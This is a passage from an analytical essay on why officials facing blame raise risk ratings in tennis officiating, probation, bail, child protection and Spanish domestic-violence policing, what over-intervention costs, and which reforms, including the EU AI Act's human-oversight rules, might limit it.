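Officials also reacted to corrections during a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls "in", and after it reversed an "in" call, they called fewer "in". The reaction to a reversed "out" call was about 9 percentage points larger. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this comparison is only suggestive.

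### Why tennis is a clean test, and how far it is from child protection

Few other studies come as close as Almog and colleagues' to isolating the effect of public correction by a machine. Hawk-Eye recorded where every ball landed, whether or not anyone challenged the call, so they could count both the balls wrongly called in and those wrongly called out. Researchers who study judges and caseworkers have to guess what would have happened under a different decision. An umpire also has no private information that would justify calling an out ball in, and nobody disputes what a correct call is. A leading official from the period told Almog and colleagues that umpires' training and assessment had not changed substantially and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

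The study was still not a randomised experiment. The matches without review came from only seven tournaments, nearly all of them earlier than the matches with review. When Almog and colleagues compared only events that appeared in both groups, the shift towards calling balls in was about two-thirds as large and could have been due to chance. The data also cannot show whether officials changed their calls to avoid embarrassment, to avoid arguments, or because they had learned where they tended to go wrong. A human reviewer with a good camera might have had the same effect as a machine.

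Child protection differs from umpiring in ways that could make the effect of blame either stronger or weaker. A social worker who makes a mistake may face an inquiry and lose her job, while an umpire faces a few seconds of booing. The crowd can see either kind of umpiring mistake if a player challenges the call, but almost nobody sees a social worker's unneeded interventions. Both differences should make social workers err on one side more than umpires do. But a social worker also knows that her mistake could hurt a child, so she has reasons to be cautious that have nothing to do with her reputation.

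Hawk-Eye also differs from a risk score in its timing and accuracy. It checks a decision after the official has made it and is nearly always right, whereas a risk score arrives beforehand and is often wrong. A social worker can argue that the tool was mistaken, but an umpire can hardly do so in front of a screen showing the ball on the line. A later injury or death, which the tool may or may not have predicted, usually exposes the social worker's error. The tennis results therefore support the general claim that people shift their mistakes towards the kind with milder consequences, but they provide little evidence about how much of the upward adjustment of scores in a probation office comes from that.

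### Skill and memory

The tennis officials' shift looked stronger in early rounds than in quarter-finals, semi-finals and finals, for which organisers can choose more skilled umpires. Almog and colleagues connect this with a study of radiologists in which the less skilled were more inclined to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because they had more reason to fear missing a real case. Similarly, the bail judges who became stricter after a defendant's violent arrest were the ones who predicted misconduct poorly. The difference between tennis rounds may be a coincidence, but it would make sense for uncertain people to lean more towards the mistake that is safer for them, because more of their cases are close calls.

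Baseball provided a similar test in 2026, when Major League Baseball began to let players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls, with an automated system reviewing the challenged calls. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,447 challenges from that season, 54 per cent of which succeeded, and more than four million calls going back to 2015. After the system overturned a call, umpires changed how they called later pitches near the same edge of the strike zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game.

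Umpires quickly returned to normal after an overturned call, which looks more like a passing reaction to public correction, much like the bail judges' temporary strictness, than like learning where the edge of the zone was. If they had learned that, the change should have lasted, though they may have learned something and then slipped back into habit. The season-long changes are harder to interpret because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone together with the challenges.

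### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied how much blame officials face while they decide whether to raise or lower a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on decision aids in law as still at an early stage, with only tentative attempts to find out what leads people to override the aids. Recent experiments have studied related questions. For example, *Don't blame me* (2026) studied moral responsibility among people overseeing drones, but it varied the number of actions they could choose from, not the consequences they would face for a bad choice.

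Almog and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The workers apparently expected the evaluator to disapprove of depending on a machine, whereas Allegheny's staff expected disapproval for ignoring one. People who are being watched do what they think the audience wants, whether that means following a score or departing from it, so an experiment on uprating would have to specify what the audience will criticise.

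A direct test could use closed probation files. Researchers would give officers the same cases and scores, and randomly assign them to expect different reviews of their ratings. One group would expect to defend every low rating given to someone who later committed a serious crime, a second would expect to defend high ratings given to people who stayed out of trouble, and a third would expect no review. If fear of blame leads officers to raise ratings, the first group should raise the most and the second the fewest.

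The officers would know no real career or victim was at stake, so the experiment would probably understate their fear. Warning them about misses might also make them think misses were more common. Researchers could check whether it had by asking each officer for a percentage as well as a category. An officer who is only protecting herself should still put Daniel's risk at 3 per cent, but move him to a higher category when she expects to be blamed for a miss.

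## What over-intervention costs

An officer who puts Daniel's risk at 3 per cent and still moves him to a higher category protects herself from blame, but Daniel then has to report more often. The public may also be less safe, because the hours she now spends on Daniel used to go to people who were more dangerous.

### The same hours for more people

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases and 1,000 staff hours to spend on people it rates high. The tool rates 100 people high, and 20 of them would do serious harm if nobody intervened. Each of the 100 gets 10 hours. Staff then raise another 150 people to high, 3 per cent of whom would do serious harm without intervention. The high group now has 250 people, of whom an average of 24.5 would do serious harm without intervention. That is 9.8 per cent of the group, down from 20 per cent, and each person now gets 4 hours instead of 10.

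The office now supervises an additional 4.5 dangerous people, but each of the original 20 gets 4 hours of supervision instead of 10. Total harm falls only if 4 hours per person prevent at least 82 per cent (20 ÷ 24.5) of the harm that 10 hours would. The table shows three possibilities, using invented percentages.

| How supervision works | Harm prevented by 10 hours | Harm prevented by 4 hours | Harms prevented before uprating | Harms prevented after | Effect on total harm |
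|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour helps equally | 50% | 20% | 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 more |
| The first few hours do most of the work | 50% | 45% | 10 | 11.0 | 1.0 fewer |
| Staff achieve little until they know a case well | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 more |

If every hour helps equally, raising more people's predicted risk reduces harm only when they are at least as dangerous as the people already in the group. But if most of the benefit comes from the first few hours with each person, raising the predicted risk of much less dangerous people can also reduce harm.

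More staff would avoid the trade-off, but the added hours would prevent fewer harms per hour. Giving all 250 people 10 hours would take another 1,500 hours and prevent 2.25 more harms, or one for every 667 hours, compared with one for every 100 hours in the original 1,000.

The office's own figures could hide the damage. In the first row of the table, harms by the 250 people rise from 14.5 to 19.6 after the uprating, but the harm rate in the high group falls from 10 to 7.8 per cent, which looks like progress. The 4.5 misses also no longer count as misses, because staff now rate those people high. After any of the 19.6 harms, an inquiry would find that the office had recognised the danger.

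In Cohen and colleagues' data on American federal probation, the tool rated about 22,000 people high risk, and officers moved another 17,001 into the same category. Police arrested 16.9 per cent of those 17,001 within two years, compared with roughly 39 per cent of matched people whom the tool had rated high risk. If the 39 per cent rate holds for everyone the tool rated high risk, adding the 17,001 lowered the category's arrest rate to about 29 per cent.

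Officers moved about 6,000 people from the low band to the high band. At two extra contacts a month each, supervising them all for a year would add about 145,000 contacts. The data don't show whether officers made time for these contacts by neglecting other people.

### Detention before trial

Bail judges can order detention before trial, a much heavier burden than extra appointments. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, measured its effects by comparing defendants whom courts had assigned almost at random to stricter or more lenient judges. This method estimates the effect of detention in cases where judges disagree, which are also the cases where fear of blame could most easily decide the outcome.

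Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, summarise results for more than 300,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had reduced the chance of having a formal job by an estimated 9.4 percentage points. About 38 per cent of detained people had such a job. The estimate is imprecise (standard error 5.7 points), so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 2.

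They also estimate that a person detained for three days loses an average of $29,000 over a working life, about two-thirds of it in earnings and the rest in unemployment insurance and tax credits. This is a large sum for people whose average income in the year before arrest was $4,524. But they assume the annual loss never fades, and their estimate of the fall in earnings ($948 a year) is smaller than its standard error.

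Detention also made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Dobbie and colleagues think being in jail weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. If so, a judge who detains someone out of caution may help produce the criminal record that makes the defendant look dangerous next time.

Detained people committed fewer crimes before trial and missed fewer court dates, so some detentions did prevent harm. The 2016 paper found no detectable effect of detention on future crime. Dobbie and Yang cite several other studies in which detention increased people's later involvement with the criminal justice system.

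More than 40 per cent of detained defendants in the two cities were never convicted. That figure doesn't measure how many people were detained unnecessarily, because an innocent defendant might have missed court if released, and a guilty one might have committed no further offences before trial.

### Closer supervision of low-risk people

Correctional agencies often follow the risk principle, which holds that the most intensive supervision and treatment should go to the people most likely to reoffend. In *Understanding the Risk Principle*, Lowenkamp and Latessa (2004) argue that breaking this rule can cause harm as well as waste money. They had followed 13,221 people in Ohio for two years, comparing people sent to 53 halfway houses and other residential facilities with people who received only supervision.

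Most of the programmes increased the rate at which low-risk people later went to prison, and the largest reduction in that rate was 9 percentage points. Two programmes, for example, cut reoffending among high-risk people by more than 30 percentage points but raised it among low-risk people by 7 and 29 points.

Lowenkamp and Latessa suggest that a low-risk person in a residential programme meets people with more criminal experience and loses contact with the job, family and friends that had kept his risk low. Some low-risk residents may also be easy to manipulate. However, the Ohio study was not a randomised trial, and staff in a residential programme have more rules to enforce and more opportunities to send someone to prison for breaking them.

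Living in a halfway house is also very different from Daniel's two extra contacts a month. Philadelphia's probation department tested something closer to his situation in 2007–08. It used a machine-learning model to find people unlikely to be charged with a serious crime within two years, then randomly assigned 1,559 of them to ordinary or reduced supervision.

In a Philadelphia trial of less intensive community supervision, two officers each supervised about 400 people in the reduced-supervision group. They planned one office visit and one telephone call every six months, and contacts fell by about 45 per cent. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment* reports no significant difference after a year in how many people faced new charges, how often they offended or how serious the offences were. The trial could have missed a small difference, particularly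 in rare crimes.

In Philadelphia, the contacts seem not to have protected the public or pushed low-risk people into crime. The main drawback of such contacts is the officer time they take up, which an agency can recover by not raising low ratings.

A later trial in the same city asked whether high-risk people would benefit from that time. The department randomly assigned 832 men whom its model had newly rated high to ordinary or intensive probation. Officers on the intensive programme were meant to have at most 50 cases each, to see every man weekly and to test him for drugs monthly. CrimeSolutions reports these results after a year:

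| Outcome within a year | Intensive probation | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Absconded at least once | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| Spent time in the local jail | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Had a hearing for breaking probation rules | 29.0% | 12.4% |
| Faced a new charge | No significant difference | |

In terms of the earlier example, 10 hours prevented no more crime than 4. If that were true everywhere, uprating would spread officers' time more thinly with little harm to public safety, but the extra contacts would also do little to protect the people whose risk level was raised. However, most of the programme's added hours went to checking and punishing, and treatment might have had more effect.

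### Investigations that find nothing

More than a third of American children go through a child-protection investigation before they turn 18, according to *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025). The paper notes that an investigation carries an implicit threat to remove the child, which can cause stress and make families distrust institutions. In the 2024 fiscal year, agencies investigated or otherwise assessed about 2.06 million reports and concluded that 532,228 children were victims, according to federal totals in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*. One report can cover several children, so these figures can't be used to calculate the share of reports in which agencies found a victim.

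English councils received 632,800 requests for children's social care in the year to March 2025. In 30.8 per cent of them, social workers decided after an assessment that the child was not in need, the highest share since the series began in 2013, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need*. The typical assessment took 33 days.

When social workers suspect significant harm, they open a more serious inquiry under section 47 of the Children Act. Social Work Today reports a record of more than 230,000 such inquiries in the same year. Only 31 per cent led to a child-protection conference, where professionals decide whether a child needs a protection plan. Almost 160,000 inquiries therefore stopped before that stage.

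An investigation that finds nothing was not necessarily a mistake, because social workers who investigated only when they were sure would miss many children. But there are so many of these investigations that even slight harm to each family adds up.

### More reports or higher ratings

An office can become overloaded because more reports arrive, because staff treat a larger share of them as dangerous, or because it has fewer staff. Only the second cause involves uprating, and it is impossible to tell from overload alone which cause is responsible.

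In England's child-protection system, section 47 inquiries rose by nearly 15 per cent between 2020 and 2025 even though referrals fell by 1.6 per cent, so councils opened about 17 per cent more inquiries per referral. The number of children on protection plans fell by 4.1 per cent over the same period. A lower threshold for investigating would produce this pattern, but referrals may also have become more serious, or councils may have found other ways to help families after an inquiry. No risk score was involved, so the figures are not direct evidence about overrides.

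Between 2014 and 2019, recorded crime in Greater Manchester rose by 29 per cent and the number of police officers fell by 9 per cent, which left about 42 per cent more crimes per officer. In *Higher workload for police officers correlates with victims withdrawing statements*, Kirchmaier and Oparina compared the same officer's cases in busy and quiet months, looking at women whom the force considered at high risk of further domestic abuse. When an officer had 10 more cases in a month, these women were 3 percentage points more likely to withdraw their complaints.

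The share of these cases that ended in withdrawal rose from 5 to 38 per cent over the period, and workload accounted for 9 per cent of the rise. Kirchmaier and Oparina think busy officers have less time to engage with victims, though they can't prove that workload caused the withdrawals. Uprating did not create this workload, but 10 more cases keep an officer just as busy whether they come from new crimes or cautious ratings, so widespread uprating could have a similar effect on the women in most danger.

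In Spain, 106,992 cases were active in VioGén on 31 October 2026. Elia gives the official breakdown: 89,541 at low risk, 16,405 at medium, 1,026 at high and 20 at extreme. Police reserve their most demanding work for high and extreme cases, so raising the risk level of a small share of the others could greatly increase that workload. Moving 1% of low-risk cases to high would add 895 cases and nearly double the number at that level.

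*En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas* (Baena, 2026) reports that the total caseload was 1.3 per cent lower at the end of August than a year earlier, although the July count had been up 5 per cent year on year. Cases that VioGén flags for possible very serious or lethal violence rose by 17.2 per cent, to 14,046. More reports can't easily explain that increase. Officers' overrides probably can't either, because a separate assessment determines the flag. But a more cautious assessment would have the same effect on workload as cautious officers.

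Some warnings also create work for people outside the police. When police identify a victim's child as vulnerable, they tell the court and prosecutors, who can then ask forensic specialists for an assessment. The number of children police considered at risk rose 21.4 per cent in a year, to 1,715.

The specialists were already struggling. The prosecution service's annual report noted "deficits" in forensic units (Europa Press, *Fiscalía ve un "avance significativo" en uso de pulseras para maltratadores*, 2026). In October the senior prosecutor for violence against women described resources as barely sufficient, and some victim assessment units were overloaded while others did not yet exist (Bolaños, *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, 2026). Overloaded courts were delaying assessments of abuse by more than a year, according to Qué!'s *Colapso en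 los juzgados por violencia de género* (2026), which cites El País.

Cautious risk ratings are probably not the main reason. A year earlier, the same courts had taken on cases of sexual violence, trafficking, forced marriage and genital mutilation, and four judges describe the effects in *Sin tiempo para tomar declaración a las víctimas* (Valdecantos, 2026). Where there is no assessment unit, the backlog in assessments also can't be blamed on police officers.

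Fear of blame can increase the number of reports as well as the risk scores. American teachers, doctors and other professionals who must report suspected abuse can face criminal or civil penalties if they don't. *Pete Buttigieg’s Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations*, from the campaign group Children's Rights, argues that this threat drives over-reporting and supports a New York bill to remove the penalties. So part of the workload that looks like public demand may come from the same pressure that leads officials to raise scores.

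### Who gets the higher ratings

Raising predicted risk burdens some groups more than others. The rates below come from Cohen and colleagues' counts of federal overrides, nearly all of which were upward.

| Group | Any override | Discretionary override |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Black | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Hispanic | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Men | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| Women | 6.7% | 5.4% |

Most of the racial gap comes from the policy on sex offences, which officers applied to 9.2 per cent of White people and 2.0 per cent of Black people. The policy also explains why men had more overrides than women, since women received only 1.9 per cent of the overrides under it. When officers used their discretion, they changed women's ratings slightly more often than men's.

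The smaller racial gap in discretionary overrides may mean that officers treated White people more cautiously, or that more White people started in the low band, where officers raise ratings most often. Telling these explanations apart would require override rates by race within each band.

The sex-offence policy also affected people serving sentences for other offences. Officers overrode the ratings of 29 per cent of people supervised for obstruction or escape, and three-quarters of those overrides relied on the policy. Some of these people may have had older convictions for sex offences.

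Orton and colleagues also found that the use of overrides in Ontario varied with gender, race and type of offence. In bail courts, the racial gap is the reverse of the federal one. Dobbie and Yang report that in 2009 the largest American counties detained 39.2 per cent of Black felony defendants and 31.2 per cent of White ones. Among defendants with similar cases, the gap varied widely by county. Harris County in Texas was 34 per cent more likely to detain a Black defendant than a White one, while Baltimore County in Maryland was 1 per cent less likely. These figures cover all detentions, including those that followed a tool's advice.

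A tool can also narrow such gaps. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that Allegheny County's screening tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate, open cases and remove children. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool.

### Records that mislead the next tool

When supervision prevents harm, dangerous people look safe in the records. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 people whom the tool rated high would have done serious harm, but giving each of the 100 people 10 hours of supervision prevented half of those harms. The records therefore show 10 harms, and the other 10 dangerous people look like false alarms. A new tool trained on these records will estimate the group's risk at 10 per cent instead of 20. If staff then rate such people lower and withdraw the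 supervision, 20 in every 100 will do serious harm.

Supervision can also make people look more dangerous than they are. In the second Philadelphia trial, intensive probation led to more jail and more hearings for broken rules, but not to more new charges. A tool trained to predict jail or rule-breaking would rate men like those on intensive probation as especially risky, although part of the difference came from how closely officers watched them. Predicting only new arrests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since close supervision can also uncover more crimes.

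The distortion is worse when the outcome is an official's decision, such as the foster-care placements that Allegheny County (2019) uses its tool to predict. A child whose family nobody investigates is unlikely to enter care, whatever happens at home. If staff become more cautious after a publicised death and remove more children from a certain kind of family, a tool trained on data from that period will give such families higher scores. Staff who follow those scores will investigate more of these families and find more reasons for removal, which will seem to confirm the prediction.

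An agency could also train a new tool on the final categories that officers assigned. In federal probation, the tool would then place almost everyone convicted of a sex offence in the top category, although police arrested only 13.8 per cent of the people whom officers had moved there under that policy. The officers' caution would become part of the score. Later officers could agree with it without recording an override, so counting overrides would no longer reveal the problem.

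### When wide uprating is worth its cost

None of this proves that officials should raise fewer ratings. The threshold formula gives a very low threshold when a miss means a death and the intervention is a phone call. If the public would accept 9,999 needless calls to prevent one killing, police should call anyone whose risk of being killed is above 1 in 10,000. Elia reports that in 2026, up to 23 November, men in Spain killed 47 women who were their current or former partners, and 13 of these women had previously reported abuse. Those 13 deaths, compared with the roughly 107,000 active cases, give a rate of about 1 in 8,000, so by this standard police should call the average woman in VioGén.

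The calls would still take time. Suppose police spend two extra hours a year on each of 10,000 women whose risk is 1 in 10,000, and this prevents half the deaths. They would spend 40,000 hours for each life saved, or a year's work for about 25 officers. Many people would think that worthwhile, but the same officers might save more lives by spending those hours on the 1,046 women at high or extreme risk.

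The best evidence for broad intervention comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared children just above and just below the score at which an agency investigates by default. The two groups were almost equally at risk, but more of the children above the cutoff were investigated. In the next two months, the group above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care. The benefit seems to have come from the investigations themselves rather than from removing children or jailing parents.

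This fits the second row of the table at the start, in which the first few hours have most of the effect. An investigation brings official attention to a family that had none, whereas both Philadelphia trials varied the amount of attention given to people who already had a probation officer. Raising many people's risk scores is easiest to defend when it leads to a first visit or call, and hardest when it moves someone who already has an officer from one appointment a month to three.

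Even so, the children in that study had scores near the cutoff, so the result may not hold for families with low scores. An investigation can also lead to more serious consequences. Parents of children just above the cutoff were more likely to go to jail, probably because investigators discovered crimes at home. Jailing these parents may have protected some children from a violent adult but separated others from a parent who had never hurt them.

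## Attempts to limit cautious overrides

Agencies can require more paperwork for overrides or narrow the rules that encourage them, but neither change gives officials less reason to fear blame when they rate a case as low risk and harm follows. That fear is harder to reduce because much of the blame comes from newspapers, voters and ministers, whom the agency doesn't control.

### Written reasons and a second signature

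Having to write down a reason should make an official notice when she doesn't have a good one, and a second signature should bring in someone less involved in the case. The US federal probation system required both for discretionary overrides, and 98 per cent of those overrides still raised the rating. The records cover no period without these requirements, so they don't show whether the requirements prevented any upward overrides. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

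Supervisors evidently approved many weak reasons for overrides. More than half of the reasons repeated something the form had already measured, and Cohen and colleagues want agencies to discourage this double counting because it can push the predicted risk too high. Officers also wrote long accounts of a person's mental illness when they could have ticked a box for a policy override, so paperwork is unlikely to deter these officers from overriding.

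A supervisor who shares the blame for a miss may have little reason to refuse an officer's request to raise a rating. Suppose Daniel's officer asks to move him from low to high because of the old threat. If the supervisor refuses and Daniel then attacks someone, the file will show that she rejected an officer's warning. Her position is much like that of someone who lowered a high score, which carried 180 units of blame in the earlier example. If the same figure applies, she will refuse only if she thinks the risk is below 0.5 per cent. Approving the request is safe, because few people will complain about Daniel's extra appointments. But when an officer asks to lower a high rating, approving the request exposes the supervisor to blame. Requiring her signature therefore makes it harder to lower ratings and does little to stop officers from raising them.

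Supervisors who have to find staff hours for investigations are under pressure to be less cautious. In Allegheny County, one supervisor declined to investigate a report partly to spare caseworkers the work. An agency could use this pressure by giving each supervisor a fixed number of hours for high-risk cases, so that approving a higher risk rating for one case would visibly leave less time for others.

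Agencies could also limit which reasons officials can give for raising a rating. Spanish police may raise an initial rating only because of a danger sign that the form doesn't cover, and a similar rule in federal probation would have excluded the most common reasons. Another proposal is to have officials record their own judgment before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, but its effect on caution is less clear. If Daniel's officer writes "moderate" and then sees that the tool rated him "low", accepting that rating leaves a record that she once thought him more dangerous.

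### Narrower rules and caps

Federal probation has changed the policy under which officers made most of their moves to the highest category. Officers could previously move anyone convicted of a sex offence there, whatever the person's score. They now have to complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level.

In the data that Cohen and colleagues studied, officers moved 17,001 people to high, 11,502 of them under this policy and only 4,153 through discretionary overrides. Changing this one rule could therefore prevent more upratings to high than ending discretionary overrides altogether. But the data end before the change, and no published follow-up appears to have measured its effect. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the new rule delays the decision without limiting what officers may decide. A longer investigation may turn up reassuring facts or more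 disturbing details of the offence. Officers could also record the same overrides as discretionary, as some already did.

Caps limit how many ratings staff may change. A cap of 3 per cent, the upper end of the strictest guideline, would have removed nearly three-quarters of the federal overrides. It would not have changed the direction of the rest, and officers might have kept the ones that best protected them from blame. A low override rate also does not guarantee good decisions. The Canadian staff studied by Guay and Parent changed only 6.5 per cent of ratings, below the more generous ceiling of 10 per cent, but their changes still made predictions less accurate for the people whose ratings they changed.

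The right override rate depends on how often staff have important information that the tool lacks, which will differ between offices. Cohen and colleagues suggest that researchers try to determine an ideal rate, since the current ceilings are only tool developers' advice. A cap that counts changes in both directions could also discourage the few downratings that staff make, a problem that a limit on upratings alone would avoid. Allegheny's staff accepted some high scores against their own judgment because they knew analysts were counting their rejections.

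If agencies banned all overrides, officers could still act on their caution in less visible ways. They might adjust their answers on the form, or leave a person in the low category and supervise him closely anyway. Cohen and colleagues conclude that agencies should keep overrides but use them sparingly.

Agencies would need fewer overrides if they recorded predicted risk separately from the amount of work a case needs. Federal officers raised some ratings because a person had to wear an electronic monitor or pay a fine. A second field on the form for extra hours would let officers arrange that work without raising the person's risk rating.

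### Light supervision as the default

In March 2020 the federal courts adopted a policy closer to a default of leniency. Until then, only people in the tool's lowest category could receive low-intensity supervision, which involves less monitoring and fewer restrictions. The new policy also recommended it for some people in the next category. They needed a score of 6 or 7, a low predicted risk of violence, and no rise in risk category by their second assessment, usually six months into supervision. Officials estimated that another 13,655 people would qualify, about 12 per cent of everyone under federal supervision.

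The policy's main purpose was to save time, because caseloads were growing while budgets shrank. It should also protect officers from blame. If someone with a score of 7 commits a serious crime, his officer can point to a national policy that recommended light supervision for people with that score.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Low/Moderate Risk Policy Change White Paper* (2023) compares how often officers saw people before and after the change. The pandemic began in the same month as the change and cut in-person contacts for everyone, so the most useful comparison is between risk groups in 2021. That year, in-person contacts fell by 15 per cent among people who met the new criteria and by 3 to 6 per cent in the other groups. Telephone and electronic contacts showed no such difference. Officers had apparently become more willing to reduce supervision of people who met the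 criteria, though not as willing as the courts had expected.

Rearrests did not rise among people who met the criteria. Of those who started supervision in 2017, 8 per cent were rearrested within a year, compared with 6 per cent of those who started in 2021. The share arrested for violent offences never exceeded 3 per cent, even over two years. However, the pandemic may have reduced crime or arrests, and the courts evaluated their own policy using simple comparisons.

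The evaluation also left out everyone whose rating an officer had overridden, so it can't show whether officers who disliked the new policy raised more people's ratings to keep them out of it. The caution that used to appear in overrides had also become part of the eligibility rules, which excluded anyone convicted of a sex offence. Yet Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that many people in this group are arrested less often than others under supervision.

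Allegheny County later applied the same idea to child-protection reports by adding a default against investigating some low-scoring ones about older children. The best test would compare children just above and just below the cutoff, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did for the county's highest scores. It would need to measure injuries among children the agency did not investigate, as well as the number of investigations avoided.

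### Reviews that look for causes instead of culprits

Agencies can also try to change what happens to staff after a miss. In 2010 the British government asked Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy, to review child protection in England. In her final report, in 2011, she argued that social workers had become too concerned with following procedures. She recommended that reviews of deaths and serious injuries examine why a decision had seemed sensible to the people who made it, given their workload and the information they had. The government adopted much of this approach in its 2013 guidance and told reviewers to avoid judging with hindsight.

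Several American child-welfare agencies, including Tennessee's, have introduced similar reviews. They draw on safety science, which studies how the design of work leads to accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. If a child died after a caseworker closed the case too early because she had 40 others, the review would treat her caseload as a cause of the death, as well as her mistake.

Such reviews should raise the action threshold by reducing the blame an official faces for a miss. But an inquiry is only one source of blame. If it accounted for 20 of the 80 units of blame pressure in the earlier example, removing it entirely would raise the threshold only from 1 to 1.25 per cent. After the death of Baby P, a gentler review would not have protected Haringey's director, Sharon Shoesmith, from the press or the minister responsible for children's services. The minister announced on television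 that he was removing her, and the Court of Appeal later ruled that he had treated her unfairly.

National figures don't show that English councils became less cautious after Munro's report. Care applications stayed far above their level before the Baby P case, and between 2020 and 2025 councils opened more child-protection inquiries per referral. These figures are a poor test of the report's effect, because guidance, budgets and families' circumstances changed too. A better test would be to introduce the new reviews in some offices before others and count how often staff leave low-risk cases alone. A survey showing that staff feel safer would not be enough, because their decisions might not have changed.

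Reviews of deaths start with a missed danger, so even reviews that are fair to staff tend to recommend ways of preventing misses. Reviewers who never study needless investigations have little reason to recommend fewer of them.

### Legal protection for a sound process

A law could protect officials from lawsuits and discipline, however the case ended, if they gathered the relevant facts, weighed them sensibly and recorded their reasons. But if the law treated a decision as sound only when it agreed with the score, officials would have even more reason to leave high ratings alone.

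Suppose instead that the law protected any properly documented decision and reduced the blame for a miss to 20 units in every case. The threshold would then be 2.5 per cent whatever the score. In the thousand-person example, raising a low score would be as easy as before, but lowering a high score would require evidence strong enough to divide the odds of harm by 6.5, compared with 33 before. A credible account of how someone's life had changed might occasionally be that strong.

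Lawsuits may not be what most officials fear. Defendants and victims generally can't sue American judges for damages over their rulings, yet just before competitive elections, judges became more likely to follow recommendations to detain. In child protection, needless removals carry more legal risk under the federal constitution than failures to protect a child. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a county had not violated a boy's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his violent father. Parents, however, can bring a constitutional claim over a wrongful removal. State laws vary, and a worker can lose her job without any lawsuit, but caution in these agencies evidently has causes other than the risk of a federal claim.

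### Reporting unneeded interventions

Agencies could make unneeded interventions more visible by reporting them alongside misses. If officials also had to answer for these figures, a small penalty could offset much greater blame for misses, because unneeded interventions are much more common. For example, an official with 80 units of blame pressure acts when the predicted risk reaches 1 per cent. A penalty of about 4 units for each unneeded intervention would return her threshold to the public's 5 per cent.

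Cautious overrides are hard to limit because nobody can tell which interventions were unnecessary. Of the 17,001 people whom federal officers moved to the high-risk category, about 14,100 were not arrested within two years, but supervision may have kept some of them from offending. An agency that penalised officers for every high-risk case without an arrest could therefore penalise them for successful supervision.

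Raised ratings are easier to judge across a group than for one person. Each office could report how many ratings its staff raised, how many staff hours the people with raised ratings took up, and how often police arrested them compared with people with the same score and unchanged ratings. The randomised trial of extra supervision suggested earlier would give the most reliable figures. The office reports would help most with officers who overestimate the risk, and less with those who fear blame.

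### Thresholds set in public

An elected or senior body could decide how many unneeded interventions are acceptable to prevent one miss, and staff would apply that decision. If a council had publicly set the threshold at 5 per cent, Daniel's officer could leave a man with a 3 per cent risk at "low" and, if he attacked someone, show that she had followed the council's policy.

Kentucky's 2011 bail law recommended leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges became more lenient, but more than half of the change had disappeared within five years, so a public decision to recommend leniency may not protect officials from blame for long.

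Officials can also get around a threshold by adjusting their estimates. An officer who wants to raise Daniel's rating can do so by putting his risk at 6 per cent instead of 3. To prevent this, the policy would have to use the tool's estimate and list the kinds of new facts that justify departing from it.

Politicians fear blame too, and a council that sets a threshold of 5 per cent has to admit in advance that it will accept some deaths or injuries. It may prefer a much lower figure, or vague instructions that leave the choice to staff. Spain's rules, which came from senior officials, forbid police to lower a woman's risk rating.

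Green proposes a related form of public control, in which an agency would have to justify in writing its decision to adopt an algorithm and show evidence that staff can oversee the tool effectively. The agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed the document and a democratic process had approved it. The proposal covers whether to adopt a tool and does not require a threshold, but the same document could state one so that voters would know which trade-off they were approving.

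### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law deals with officials' use of scores mainly by requiring human oversight. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

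These requirements do not yet apply to risk scores. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that include law enforcement, as National Law Review explains. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, one reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. They had published only one standard by October 2026. The requirements may not cover many of the tools in use, because the Act defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, and a simple points-based form may not qualify.

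Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention officials who override a system out of excessive caution. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the drafting history doesn't explain why. The paper also finds that the developer is responsible for making awareness of the bias possible, although the bias occurs in the agency that uses the system, where workload and management also affect it. The correct decision is often unknown, which makes it hard to prove that the bias occurred or to count unneeded interventions.

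Teaching staff only about automation bias might make them more cautious. Officers who have learned to distrust the computer, and who expect blame mainly for failing to predict harm, will probably distrust its low scores most. Training could counter this by showing them how often upratings, as well as low scores, turn out to be wrong.

One part of Article 14 does guard against unneeded intervention. When a system identifies someone biometrically, for example by face recognition, two qualified people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This makes it harder to intervene, while Allegheny's rule on high scores has the opposite effect. But the requirement does not cover risk scores, and lawmakers can exempt the police from it if they consider it disproportionate.

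### Green's objection to oversight duties

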